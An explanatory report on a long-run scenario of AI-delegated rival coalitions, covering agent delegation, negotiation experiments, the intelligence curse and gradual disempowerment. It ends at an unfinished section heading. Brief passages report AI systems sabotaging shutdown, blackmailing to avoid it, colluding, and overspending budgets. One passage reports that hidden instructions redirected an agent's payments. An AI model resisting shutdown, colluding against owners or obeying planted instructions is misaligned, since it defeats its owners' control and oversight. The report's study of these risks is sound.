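# Rival AI-run coalitions and trade between them as a long-run outcome of transformative AI

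## The scenario and the six premises it rests on

Several writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have considered a future in which people, firms and states hand most of their resources to AI agents, and the agents form a few rival coalitions that trade with one another. The resources are land, energy, minerals, factories and computing power on Earth, and later perhaps the matter and energy of other planets and stars. The division among the coalitions might last a very long time. Nobody has presented the whole scenario as a single argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly working on other questions and who disagree about some of those parts.

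Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account, whereas a simple chatbot only answers the question it is given. AI agents are still well short of being able to run a fortune unsupervised for decades. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the strongest model the research organisation METR had tested by May 2026 could finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

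An AI system is aligned with someone when it reliably pursues what that person wants it to pursue, and unaligned when it pursues something else. An aligned system can still behave badly, since one aligned with a tyrant does what the tyrant wants. An owner is a person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent manages resources. An AI delegate is an agent that an owner has authorised to manage, invest and trade those resources. A coalition is a group of owners and delegates that pool resources and deal with outsiders as a group. Its share is the fraction of all usable resources that it controls.

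### Three coalitions

Suppose that some decades after transformative AI arrives, three coalitions control 60%, 30% and 10% of all usable resources. These figures are only illustrative. The 60% coalition consists of a large state, the AI companies on its territory, their shareholders, and the citizens who hold stakes through pension funds. The 30% coalition consists of a rival state, its AI companies, and a few dependent neighbours. The 10% coalition is a looser group of a dozen middle-sized countries that never built a leading AI system but kept their ports, mines and chip-making equipment, plus some wealthy people who trusted neither of the larger coalitions.

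Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for countries in that last position. Under the plan, they would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving fastest, then use it to ensure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. If the plan succeeded, the result would look roughly like the 10% coalition.

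One owner in a coalition might be a national pension fund. Its trustees tell their AI delegate to keep the members safe and well off, to preserve a particular stretch of rainforest, and to leave everything else open until they or their successors decide. The delegate buys power stations, commissions other AI systems to run them, sells the surplus and reinvests most of the proceeds. It also bargains with the coalition's other delegates over how much each owner pays towards common defence and what terms to offer outsiders. The trustees may still approve the larger decisions, though they may have stopped reading the reports after twenty years of good results.

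Most of the trade between coalitions would be ordinary, such as energy for chips, or ore for a place in a launch schedule. In some trades, though, one coalition would give up resources in return for a change in how another behaves. Suppose the owners in the 10% coalition care a great deal that nobody builds digital minds that suffer, while the owners in the 60% coalition mainly want more territory and have no particular wish to build such minds. The small coalition can hand over one percentage point of all resources in return for a ban on such minds throughout the large coalition's territory. The shares become 61%, 30% and 9%, and both sides of the trade prefer the result.

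A coalition with a small share could still be rich. If usable resources grow a thousandfold as the coalitions expand into space, 10% of them would be a hundred times what the whole world had at the start. But the largest coalition's 60% is more than the other two's 30% and 10% combined, so if more resources mean more power, the smaller coalitions cannot hold it in check just by joining forces. If it leaves them alone, it must have another reason, such as the losses and effort involved in seizing what they hold, the gains from trade, or agreements it cannot easily break.

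### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the scenario is a distinction based on how many powers are at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton, or single dominant power, as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth will eventually end up with a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and regional alliances, and better surveillance or reliable lie detection might complete that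 trend.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "multipolar scenario" for an outcome in which no single agent takes over the world. The book discusses such scenarios only briefly. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, warns against taking this brevity as a sign of consensus. It names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

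Hanson's case rests on his view that intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities. On this view, one small project could outgrow the rest of the world only by improving thousands of those abilities faster than everyone else combined. He argued the point in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI system could pull far ahead of all others, and a later book collects the exchange between them and their colleagues. Under a project proposal in the files of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Hanson would work out the social consequences of AI, assuming that no one actor dominates its creation or use.

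*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano 2014) is probably the first clear statement of the idea that shares of the world's resources might stay fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. He argued that AI could change this, so that whoever held 1% of the world's resources shortly after human-level AI arrived might keep that 1% for a very long time. He called this "plausible though very far from certain". The essay contains nothing about coalitions or treaties.

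*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes something close to the whole scenario. The essay sorts futures by whether one AI controls everything or many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. It distinguishes two kinds of future with many AIs: an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of AIs are in a more or less stable balance, and a "fully diluted" world with almost endless numbers of them. It considers the conditions for a single dominant power rather constraining and expects an oligopoly if nobody gains a decisive lead early on. A footnote suggests that the AIs could escape the resulting stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to the power each had on Earth. That footnote contains much of the second half of the argument below, but only as a suggestion. The essay treats such a deal as an obvious equilibrium and leaves the discussion to a later post.

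These writers have different parties in mind. In the 2026 essay, the AIs mostly act for themselves. Christiano wrote of values controlling resources, and treated people and organisations as mixtures of values. Others think in terms of nations. In the three-coalition example, the parties are human owners and the AI agents act for them. That version of the argument depends on the first two premises.

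### The six premises

The scenario needs all of the following.

1. Owners delegate their resources to AI agents, and the agents pursue what the owners want. Christiano pointed out why an owner might like the arrangement. People die, and it is hard to find a successor who shares one's values, whereas it may be possible to design a machine manager that shares them exactly and to keep it, or copies of it, running indefinitely.

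2. Everyone else respects what the owners own. The chapter that *Superintelligence 17* summarises takes strong protection of property rights as a starting condition. Given that and cheap machine substitutes for workers, capital earns all the income, and people who own capital become very rich. Without the protection, the conclusion about rich owners does not follow.

3. Shares then change little. If this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the first also controls the second, then growth leaves relative positions alone. Human labour has always spoiled this pattern, because nobody can own the next generation of people. Christiano's claim is that AI would remove the obstacle.

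4. The agents form several coalitions and not one. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a leading AI may be able to beat any single rival but not a group of them, and the rivals can see this coming and combine.

5. The coalitions trade rather than fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a legal proposal to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages, rests on the claim that the gains from trade far exceed those from war.

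6. The coalitions make the division durable. One of the stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has the leading nations stay level with one another until they sign a treaty, which AI systems then enforce. Each side can verify that those systems comply, and no nation can ever take over a large part of the others. That would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it.

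The support for these premises is uneven. The third and fourth have worked-out arguments behind them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes its claim about trade and war for humans and AIs making many small exchanges, by analogy with trade between countries. Applying that claim to armed coalitions that are dividing up everything there is requires a further step. The only support so far for the sixth premise is a story in which a treaty works.

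The fourth premise also faces an objection from the other direction. *Utopia in the Fog* argues that if no single agent can reach superintelligence fast enough to outcompete the rest, then three or four agents can't either, so we should expect scores or even billions of agents at the top level. This argument counts against a world with only three or four powerful agents, but much less against one with three or four coalitions, because agents can join into coalitions long after the technology has spread.

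### Outcomes that are easy to confuse with it

If the fourth premise fails, the likely result is a single dominant power. Property and trade might continue, but only as long as that power allowed them. The boundary between the two outcomes is blurry. Bostrom allowed a singleton to contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and he counted even a universal, self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it coordinated the world well enough. If the three coalitions sign their treaty and build a joint AI system strong enough to hold any of them to it, that system will block threats to itself and decide who gets which territory, so it looks much like a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies the same sort of arrangement as multipolar. It seems more useful to ask whose aims determine what happens to the resources than what to call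 the enforcer. The scenario holds as long as the owners behind the 60%, the 30% and the 10% each decide about their own part.

If the first or second premise fails on a large enough scale and AI systems keep the resources for themselves, the result is a takeover by unaligned AI. Several unaligned AIs could then form coalitions, trade and sign treaties as in the example, but without human owners. Mixed cases are also possible. Christiano, for example, worried that much of the influence might shift to machines with alien values without any catastrophe.

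*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional forecast in which the leading AI company has two rivals only one month behind it. In one contribution to the online discussion of the forecast, an AI called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and enforces a treaty. The treaty limits one AI system to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and the remainder reaches people through companies and markets. This is a mixed case, because it has all the mechanisms of this report's scenario, but up to three quarters of space goes to the AIs and a single enforcer has power over them.

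In open-ended competition, no one's aims, human or machine, steer the outcome. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But a given piece of land fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a hypothetical version with AI, in which automated investment funds put money into automated companies until there are corporations "controlled by nobody but themselves".

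Assadi's definition excludes bargains. He counts a path as chosen if the dominant actors could have agreed on it beforehand, even if it fully satisfies none of them. A 60/30/10 division with trade is such a compromise. He also names three conditions that could each in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. The scenario has no world government, at least in the ordinary sense, so it has to rely on the other two.

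The coalitions could still slide into open-ended competition without anyone breaking a treaty. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how an AI that spends part of its effort on helping people expands more slowly than one that puts everything into colonising space, and so ends up with less space. A delegate under that pressure has a reason to keep postponing its owner's wishes. The 10% coalition might then keep its 10% but never spend any of it on the rainforest or anything else the trustees wanted.

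Few people have put numbers on any of this. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control, and a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if it does. It gives a one-third chance that the project aims for a multipolar outcome, and a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case. These figures, which are one person's guesses, imply about a 17% chance of a single dominant power, 25% of a multipolar world and 58% of catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses control. "Multipolar" here means only that no nation gains a decisive advantage before the end of this century. It would therefore include open-ended competition without stable shares or peaceful trade, provided that people kept some control.

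## Why people would hand resources to AI agents, and whether the agents would serve them

The first premise is that owners will hand their resources to AI agents and that the agents will then pursue what the owners want. A fair amount of economic reasoning supports the claim that owners will hand over their resources. The claim that agents will pursue the owners' goals is harder to support, because most of the evidence so far comes from agents haggling over single purchases.

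### Three degrees of delegation

The lowest degree of delegation is advice, where a pension fund's trustees ask an AI system which power stations look underpriced and then place the orders themselves. The next is management under instructions, where the trustees set a budget, a list of permitted investments and a lowest acceptable selling price, and the agent trades within those limits. The highest is open-ended authority, where they tell the agent roughly what they care about and let it choose the investments, trading partners and terms, including in situations nobody foresaw. The pension fund in the three-coalition example had given its agent open-ended authority.

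*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI in multi-party negotiations, uses a similar division into advisors, coaches and delegates. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that help people make better decisions in a market from agents that do the whole job, such as negotiating a contract. These economists expect firms to adopt agents in three stages. At first, agents help with single tasks while people make all the decisions. Then agents take over the routine steps, and people spend their time on judgement and oversight. Finally, firms reorganise the work around agents that deal directly with other agents. Their analysis leaves out superintelligence, so it covers the early part of the path to this scenario but little of the end.

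### What moves owners from one degree to the next

The simplest reason to delegate to an AI agent is a better return for less effort. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people already hire intermediaries whose time is cheaper than their own or who are better at the job. An owner might even accept slightly worse decisions from an AI agent if those decisions cost almost nothing. The same researchers expect agents to spread first through markets where people already use human agents, such as property, job search and some kinds of investment. Large owners such as pension funds usually employ human managers already, so their trustees would be replacing those managers rather than giving up work they do themselves.

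Speed is another reason to hand resources to AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, compare future agent markets with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. They think "high-frequency negotiation" could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is now. AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for anyone to check as they happen. An owner who insists on approving each deal loses deals to faster rivals.

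People would also have reason to use an agent because bargaining without one would put them at a disadvantage if everyone else had one. Imagine a hundred owners with surplus electricity to sell, ninety-nine of whom have agents that compare every bid within a second. The hundredth refers all bids to a committee that meets weekly. By the time it meets, the best buyers have signed contracts with other owners. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, count this gap between having an agent and having none as the most basic inequality that AI agents could create, and they include people who refuse to use one on principle.

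This pressure can work even if everybody would have preferred the slower arrangement. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. AI has made applying so easy that many firms report several times as many applications as in previous years. Each applicant had a good reason to use AI, but their combined applications cause congestion.

It is less clear how far the pressure to delegate goes. It easily pushes owners from taking an agent's advice to letting it manage their resources under instructions, since an adviser that needs approval for every suggestion is only as fast as the person approving them. But an agent can act just as fast within limits as without them, so the owner loses only the opportunities that the limits rule out. That loss could become large. If technology changes every month, last year's list of permitted investments will be useless, and owners may keep loosening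 the limits until few remain. But that pace of change is a guess, and the economists' arguments don't establish it.

### Cheaper bargaining

A transaction cost is anything people must spend to make a deal, apart from the price. They have to find each other, learn prices, haggle, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because buying everything on the market, one contract at a time, costs too much. He later argued that if transaction costs were low enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by a private deal.

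Suppose a factory earns $1,000 a day by burning dirty fuel, and the smoke costs each of 500 households $3 a day, or $1,500 in all. If the households paid the factory $1,200 a day to stop, both sides would gain. But if organising the payment and watching the chimney costs each household $2 a day, the total is $1,000, twice the $500 there is to gain, so the smoke continues. If AI agents did the same work for 10 cents per household a day, the total would be $50 and the deal would be worth making.

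Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, builds a vision of politics on this possibility in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their wishes in detail and bargains for them with millions of other agents. If a family has an asthmatic child, its agent charges diesel lorries more to enter the street, and each lorry's agent compares the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the charge. Ten thousand residents could form a bargaining coalition almost instantly and name a single price for putting up with a factory. For some community decisions, Krier would give each person an equal vote regardless of wealth.

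Krier recognises that some people will hold out for an absurd price. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, he would have each homeowner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software would then turn the figures into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because an exaggerated figure can block the deal but can't raise the payment. That doesn't seem right if every homeowner must consent. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, the common payment has to be at least $50,000 each. If the developer would pay up to $200,000 in total, an owner who guesses that limit can claim $65,000. The deal still goes through, at $195,000, and everyone gets $65,000. Krier's second safeguard, a recurring fee in proportion to the price an owner claims, would discourage this sort of bluff, but only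 if someone has the power to collect it.

AI agents reduce two kinds of transaction cost, but not equally. They make it much easier to find people, exchange offers and draft contracts. They do less about each side's incentive to mislead the other, because a clever agent can also bluff for its owner.

Lower transaction costs could also change how large organisations become, but predictions conflict. Shahidi and colleagues expect a shift in what firms make for themselves and what they buy from others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a force towards bigger firms. People pass on information slowly and need supervision, which has always limited how large a firm can get, and AI agents may have neither weakness. Since AI makes it easier both to deal with outsiders and to run a huge organisation, we can't predict from this theory alone whether the world ends up with many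 small traders or a few giants. The scenario requires something in between, where coordination is easy enough to hold thousands of owners together in one coalition and trade is easy enough that the coalitions don't need to merge.

Tomašev and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, are more worried about the transition. They expect an economy of AI agents to arise by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless people deliberately build it differently. A crisis among agents could then spread to everyone. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers blame on automated trading. They propose partial barriers, such as separate currencies for agents, along with auctions to divide resources fairly and "mission economies" that steer agents towards shared goals. No firm or state could put up such barriers alone, because how open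 the agent economy is to the human one depends on everybody's choices together.

Krier concedes that his vision is limited by a problem the economist Daron Acemoglu has pointed out: people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it. This matters more for coalitions than for neighbours, because a court can make the factory keep its promise to the households, but armed coalitions have no court above them, however easily their agents can negotiate.

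### How an agent can fail its owner

Anyone who delegates faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent may want something different from the principal (here, the owner), who can't see everything the agent does. The usual remedies for human agents are bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent need not dislike work, so its designers could in theory remove the temptation to shirk. But designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation, just as lawyers can't write a contract that covers every contingency. Today's training methods also leave a system's goals opaque, so an agent may be very good at pursuing a goal that nobody is sure of.

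Even a willing agent can fail to do what its owner wants. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an owner's failure to say what they want from an agent's failure to understand it. Better models reduce misunderstandings, but they may help much less when owners can't express what they want or haven't yet decided.

Small errors of this kind can add up quickly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones", each a slightly inaccurate copy of a person, search an unlimited population for a good match for that person. If enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. The pension fund's trustees are in a similar position. Their agent could measure the members' income and the area of rainforest, but it also has to leave everything else open. That covers more dimensions than anybody could list, and the agent has to guess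 which of them the trustees or their successors would mind losing.

An agent with aims of its own is a more serious problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers trained to write code with security holes, and which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. In other tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests were artificial and don't show how often such things would happen in ordinary use. But an owner who delegates for decades should fear resistance to correction most, because the owner would need to correct the agent to repair any other mistake. If many agents resisted correction, delegation would give unaligned AI the resources it needs to compete with people for influence.

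Owners who choose their agents separately may also end up with nearly the same agent. Hadfield and Koh explain that individual buyers' mistakes leave market prices sound only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Copies of one model will often make the same mistake. They may also reach agreement with each other unusually easily. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that most of the models tested reached agreement more often with models from their own series, as GPT-4o did in four of five markets. Shared training may simply give them compatible negotiating styles.

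This matters a great deal for a coalition like the one with 10% of resources, whose members never built a leading AI system. If it rents its delegates from a company in the 60% coalition, the same developer may have built the agents representing both sides. Otherwise, it has to send weaker agents of its own. Freely downloadable models are another option, but Sharp and colleagues warn that running them well takes considerable computing power and expertise.

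Agents can also collude. Pricing algorithms have learned, without being told to, to keep prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory experiments and, it seems, at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. According to research that Hadfield and Koh survey, one cause may be that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to learn that undercutting is profitable. This collusion enriches the algorithms' owners at their customers' expense, so the algorithms are still serving their owners. Collusion against owners would threaten the scenario, for instance if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both reported a fair price and kept part of the goods for their own purposes.

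Finally, a loyal agent can hurt its owner by being too tough, though some toughness can help. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a person can gain by bargaining through someone less eager for a deal. In a standard model by Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value to them with each round of delay. Let *a* be the fraction of its value that the sum keeps from one round to the next for the first proposer, and *b* the same fraction for the other party. If both know these figures and bargain rationally, the first proposer gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the total. With both at 0.9, that is about 53%. If the first proposer can send an agent that genuinely acts as though *a* were 0.99, its share rises to about 92%.

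The other owner can do the same, and then the split returns to roughly half each. But both owners might instead build agents that refuse any offer below 60%, and those two agents can never agree. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" here, because choosing an AI agent's preferences is easier than finding a human negotiator who is exactly stubborn enough.

### What happened when agents traded

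Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried delegation to AI agents with its own staff. It first let Claude run a small shop in its office, and in December 2025 it set up a market, described in *Project Deal* (2026). The 69 employees who took part had $100 each to spend, and each spoke to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and on what terms. Their agents then posted listings on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

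Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one run counted, an all-Opus one, and the employees learned which only after filling in a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, but the employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

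The stronger model got better terms. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, at an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them. Anthropic couldn't distinguish this from chance, but with so few people it would have missed a fairly substantial preference.

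Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models played buyer and seller against one another, haggling for up to 30 rounds. The seller knew the wholesale price and the buyer had a budget. Compared with sales in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both parts, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the sale price by 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the sale price, because the wholesale price stays the same.

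Some agents in that study also exceeded their owners' budgets. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, and even o3, the best negotiator overall, did so in 2.7%. Buying agents with large budgets, which an agent managing a fortune would also have, bargained less hard and got smaller discounts. Some of them told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

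Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, complicate the idea that the stronger agent wins. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract in 9,840 trials, where only the buyer knew the demand for the product. More capable models created more value and made fewer blunders. The weakest group signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

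Who gained depended more on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise reports no consistent link between a model's size and its success in negotiation. A stronger model from the same company usually seems to be the better choice, but that advantage doesn't hold reliably in a market with several developers.

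The owner's instructions mattered even more in Liang and Xu's experiment. How patient each agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation in who got what that their design produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The two results may be compatible, because Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience and told the other side that number, whereas an employee's request in Project Deal to "negotiate hard" gave the other agents no reason to concede anything.

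Agents also need to recognize when they are in a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models opened with extreme demands and largely ignored whether the seller had good alternatives or was short of time. Coalitions could hardly rely on such agents, because the terms they could get would depend on how well each side could manage without a deal.

Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. Customers wanted, for example, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music, and an order counted as a success only if it met every requirement. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still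 when they received more search results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced the benefit to customers by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents in this market chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A business there gains more from a faster reply than from a better product, which gives owners a strong reason to let their agents answer without asking anyone. Some agents were also easy to deceive. Fake instructions hidden in a restaurant's description could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to that restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick the researchers tried.

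### Unequal agents over a long time

A few per cent on the price of one car matters little, but agents in this scenario would bargain continually, so small losses could add up. If an owner's agent loses 1% of the owner's resources each year relative to everyone else, the owner is left with about 61% of the original share after fifty years. A coalition that began with 10% of all resources would have about 6%. The 1% is only an illustration, since none of the experiments measured a yearly loss. Delegation is supposed to help owners keep their shares, but it could slowly erode the shares of those with weaker agents.

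Sharp and colleagues point out that people can differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have. These gaps can reinforce one another, since a firm with a million excellent agents can examine far more options than a person with one mediocre agent. But the gaps also narrow as AI gets cheaper to run, and for many tasks a better model may add little once an agent is good enough. Big coalitions would also be much better placed than the consumers in these studies, because even the one with 10% of all resources could afford excellent agents if somebody were willing to sell them.

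It is hard to know how well the results would apply to open-ended authority, because none of the experiments involved any. Even in Project Deal, where nobody could intervene, the agents worked from a list of goods and prices, with $100 each. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to mistakes by the agents, since nothing in the design gave an agent a reason to work against its customer. The other experiments seem to have given agents no such reason either, so all of them tested competence and could hardly test loyalty. Mistakes like these should become rarer as models improve, as they did between Liang and Xu's weakest and strongest groups, but disloyalty might not. A capable agent with aims of its own could do very well in every one of these tests.

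Anthropic's employees could also see within days what their agents had bought. A pension fund's trustees would probably notice if their agent kept losing money, because they could compare their returns with those of other funds. But they would find it much harder to tell whether it had conceded too much in one large bargain with no close precedent, and they might learn only after several decades whether it had kept their options open.

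Bansal and colleagues recommend that people stay involved in high-stakes transactions. Competition makes this expensive in everyday trade, but it matters much less for decisions that would permanently divide resources, since a treaty over who owns which part of space doesn't have to be signed within a second. Owners could let agents run their power stations and sell their electricity, but decide on permanent transfers themselves, and they would lose little by taking a few days to do so.

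## Would human owners keep what they own?

Even a loyal delegate is of limited use to an owner whose property someone else can take. Ownership usually combines three things. Legal title is a record, which registries and courts accept, that something belongs to a particular person, firm or state. Effective control means the owner's decisions determine what happens to the property. The power to defend a claim means the owner, or someone acting for the owner, can stop others from taking the property. Today a person with title can usually regain control by going to court, because the police will enforce the judgment. The second premise, that everyone else respects what the owners own, fails if only the title survives.

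Forty years on, the pension fund with the rainforest might still be the registered owner of a dozen power stations. If its trustees voted to sell two of them and buy more forest, the delegate could answer that both stations supply other automated firms under contracts no person has read, and that the penalties for ending those contracts would exceed the sale price. The trustees would have lost control, because nobody on their staff could check this and every adviser they could hire would be an AI system from the company that built the delegate.

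So the trustees sue and win, but the machines that guard the power stations take orders from the coalition's defence office, which ignores the judgment. The fund's members can't pressure that office by striking, refusing to serve or withholding taxes, because none of them works or fights and the state's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. The trustees have now also lost the power to defend their claim. They still hold the title, and they receive a generous yearly payment for as long as the coalition chooses to send it.

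*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general form of this outcome, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but no longer influence where civilisation is going. It counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

### When nobody needs people's work

Most people have never had an army or a fortune, and much of their leverage has come from states and firms needing their work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people and make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work at least as well as people can.) The essay became part of a series called *The Intelligence Curse*, and the problem is now known by that name.

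The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to build schools and keep courts honest, because educated and secure workers pay more tax. That reason is much weaker for a government funded by oil, and it would be similarly weak for every government if most revenue came from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States. A steep rise in those figures would be an early sign of the curse.

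But countries with the same resource income can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

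Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Some share the money because they fear what will happen if they don't. The comparison with AI is worrying because a government with automated surveillance and police might have little to fear. Norway is a more reassuring case. It also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any, so it may matter a lot which institutions exist when the money arrives.

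The intelligence curse also threatens some owners much more than others. If AI entrenches existing powers, the founders of AI companies and the officials who command the police may keep their property more securely than ever. A retired teacher's small pension is worth only what the state is willing to enforce. The 60% coalition in the earlier example could keep its whole share while the millions of savers inside it lose their holdings to a few hundred people.

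### Losing control by reasonable steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting against them. These systems now serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output pays for labour, so an economy that ignored people would have hardly any customers or workers.

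A government might automate itself through a series of decisions that could each be popular. It could replace tax officials because software costs less, police officers because machines take no bribes, and court staff because cases have been taking years. Together, these decisions would remove the officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd and the clerks who might apply a bad law leniently. If AI had also replaced most workers, the government would no longer depend on their taxes either. A country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals.

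Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than they are now, but their role in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment alone would break the second premise, because the scenario says that human owners decide what happens to the 60%, the 30% and the 10%, and people can be rich without making those decisions.

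Attempts to repair the damage can make it worse. If the state replaces wages lost to automation with payments, people have an income again, but the state gains power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

Important work could start to drift away from human values before AI agents replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, points out that workers will probably first compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. If those teams win out because they are more efficient, but what they produce reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, the drift will have begun while people still appear to be doing the work.

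*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of those accounts as forecasts, but it is weaker here because this scenario begins after transformative AI has arrived.

The loss of wages explains why workers lose influence, but not why shareholders would. If capital earns all the income, its owners should do very well, as long as the machines running it still work for them.

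### Would automated firms stop paying their shareholders?

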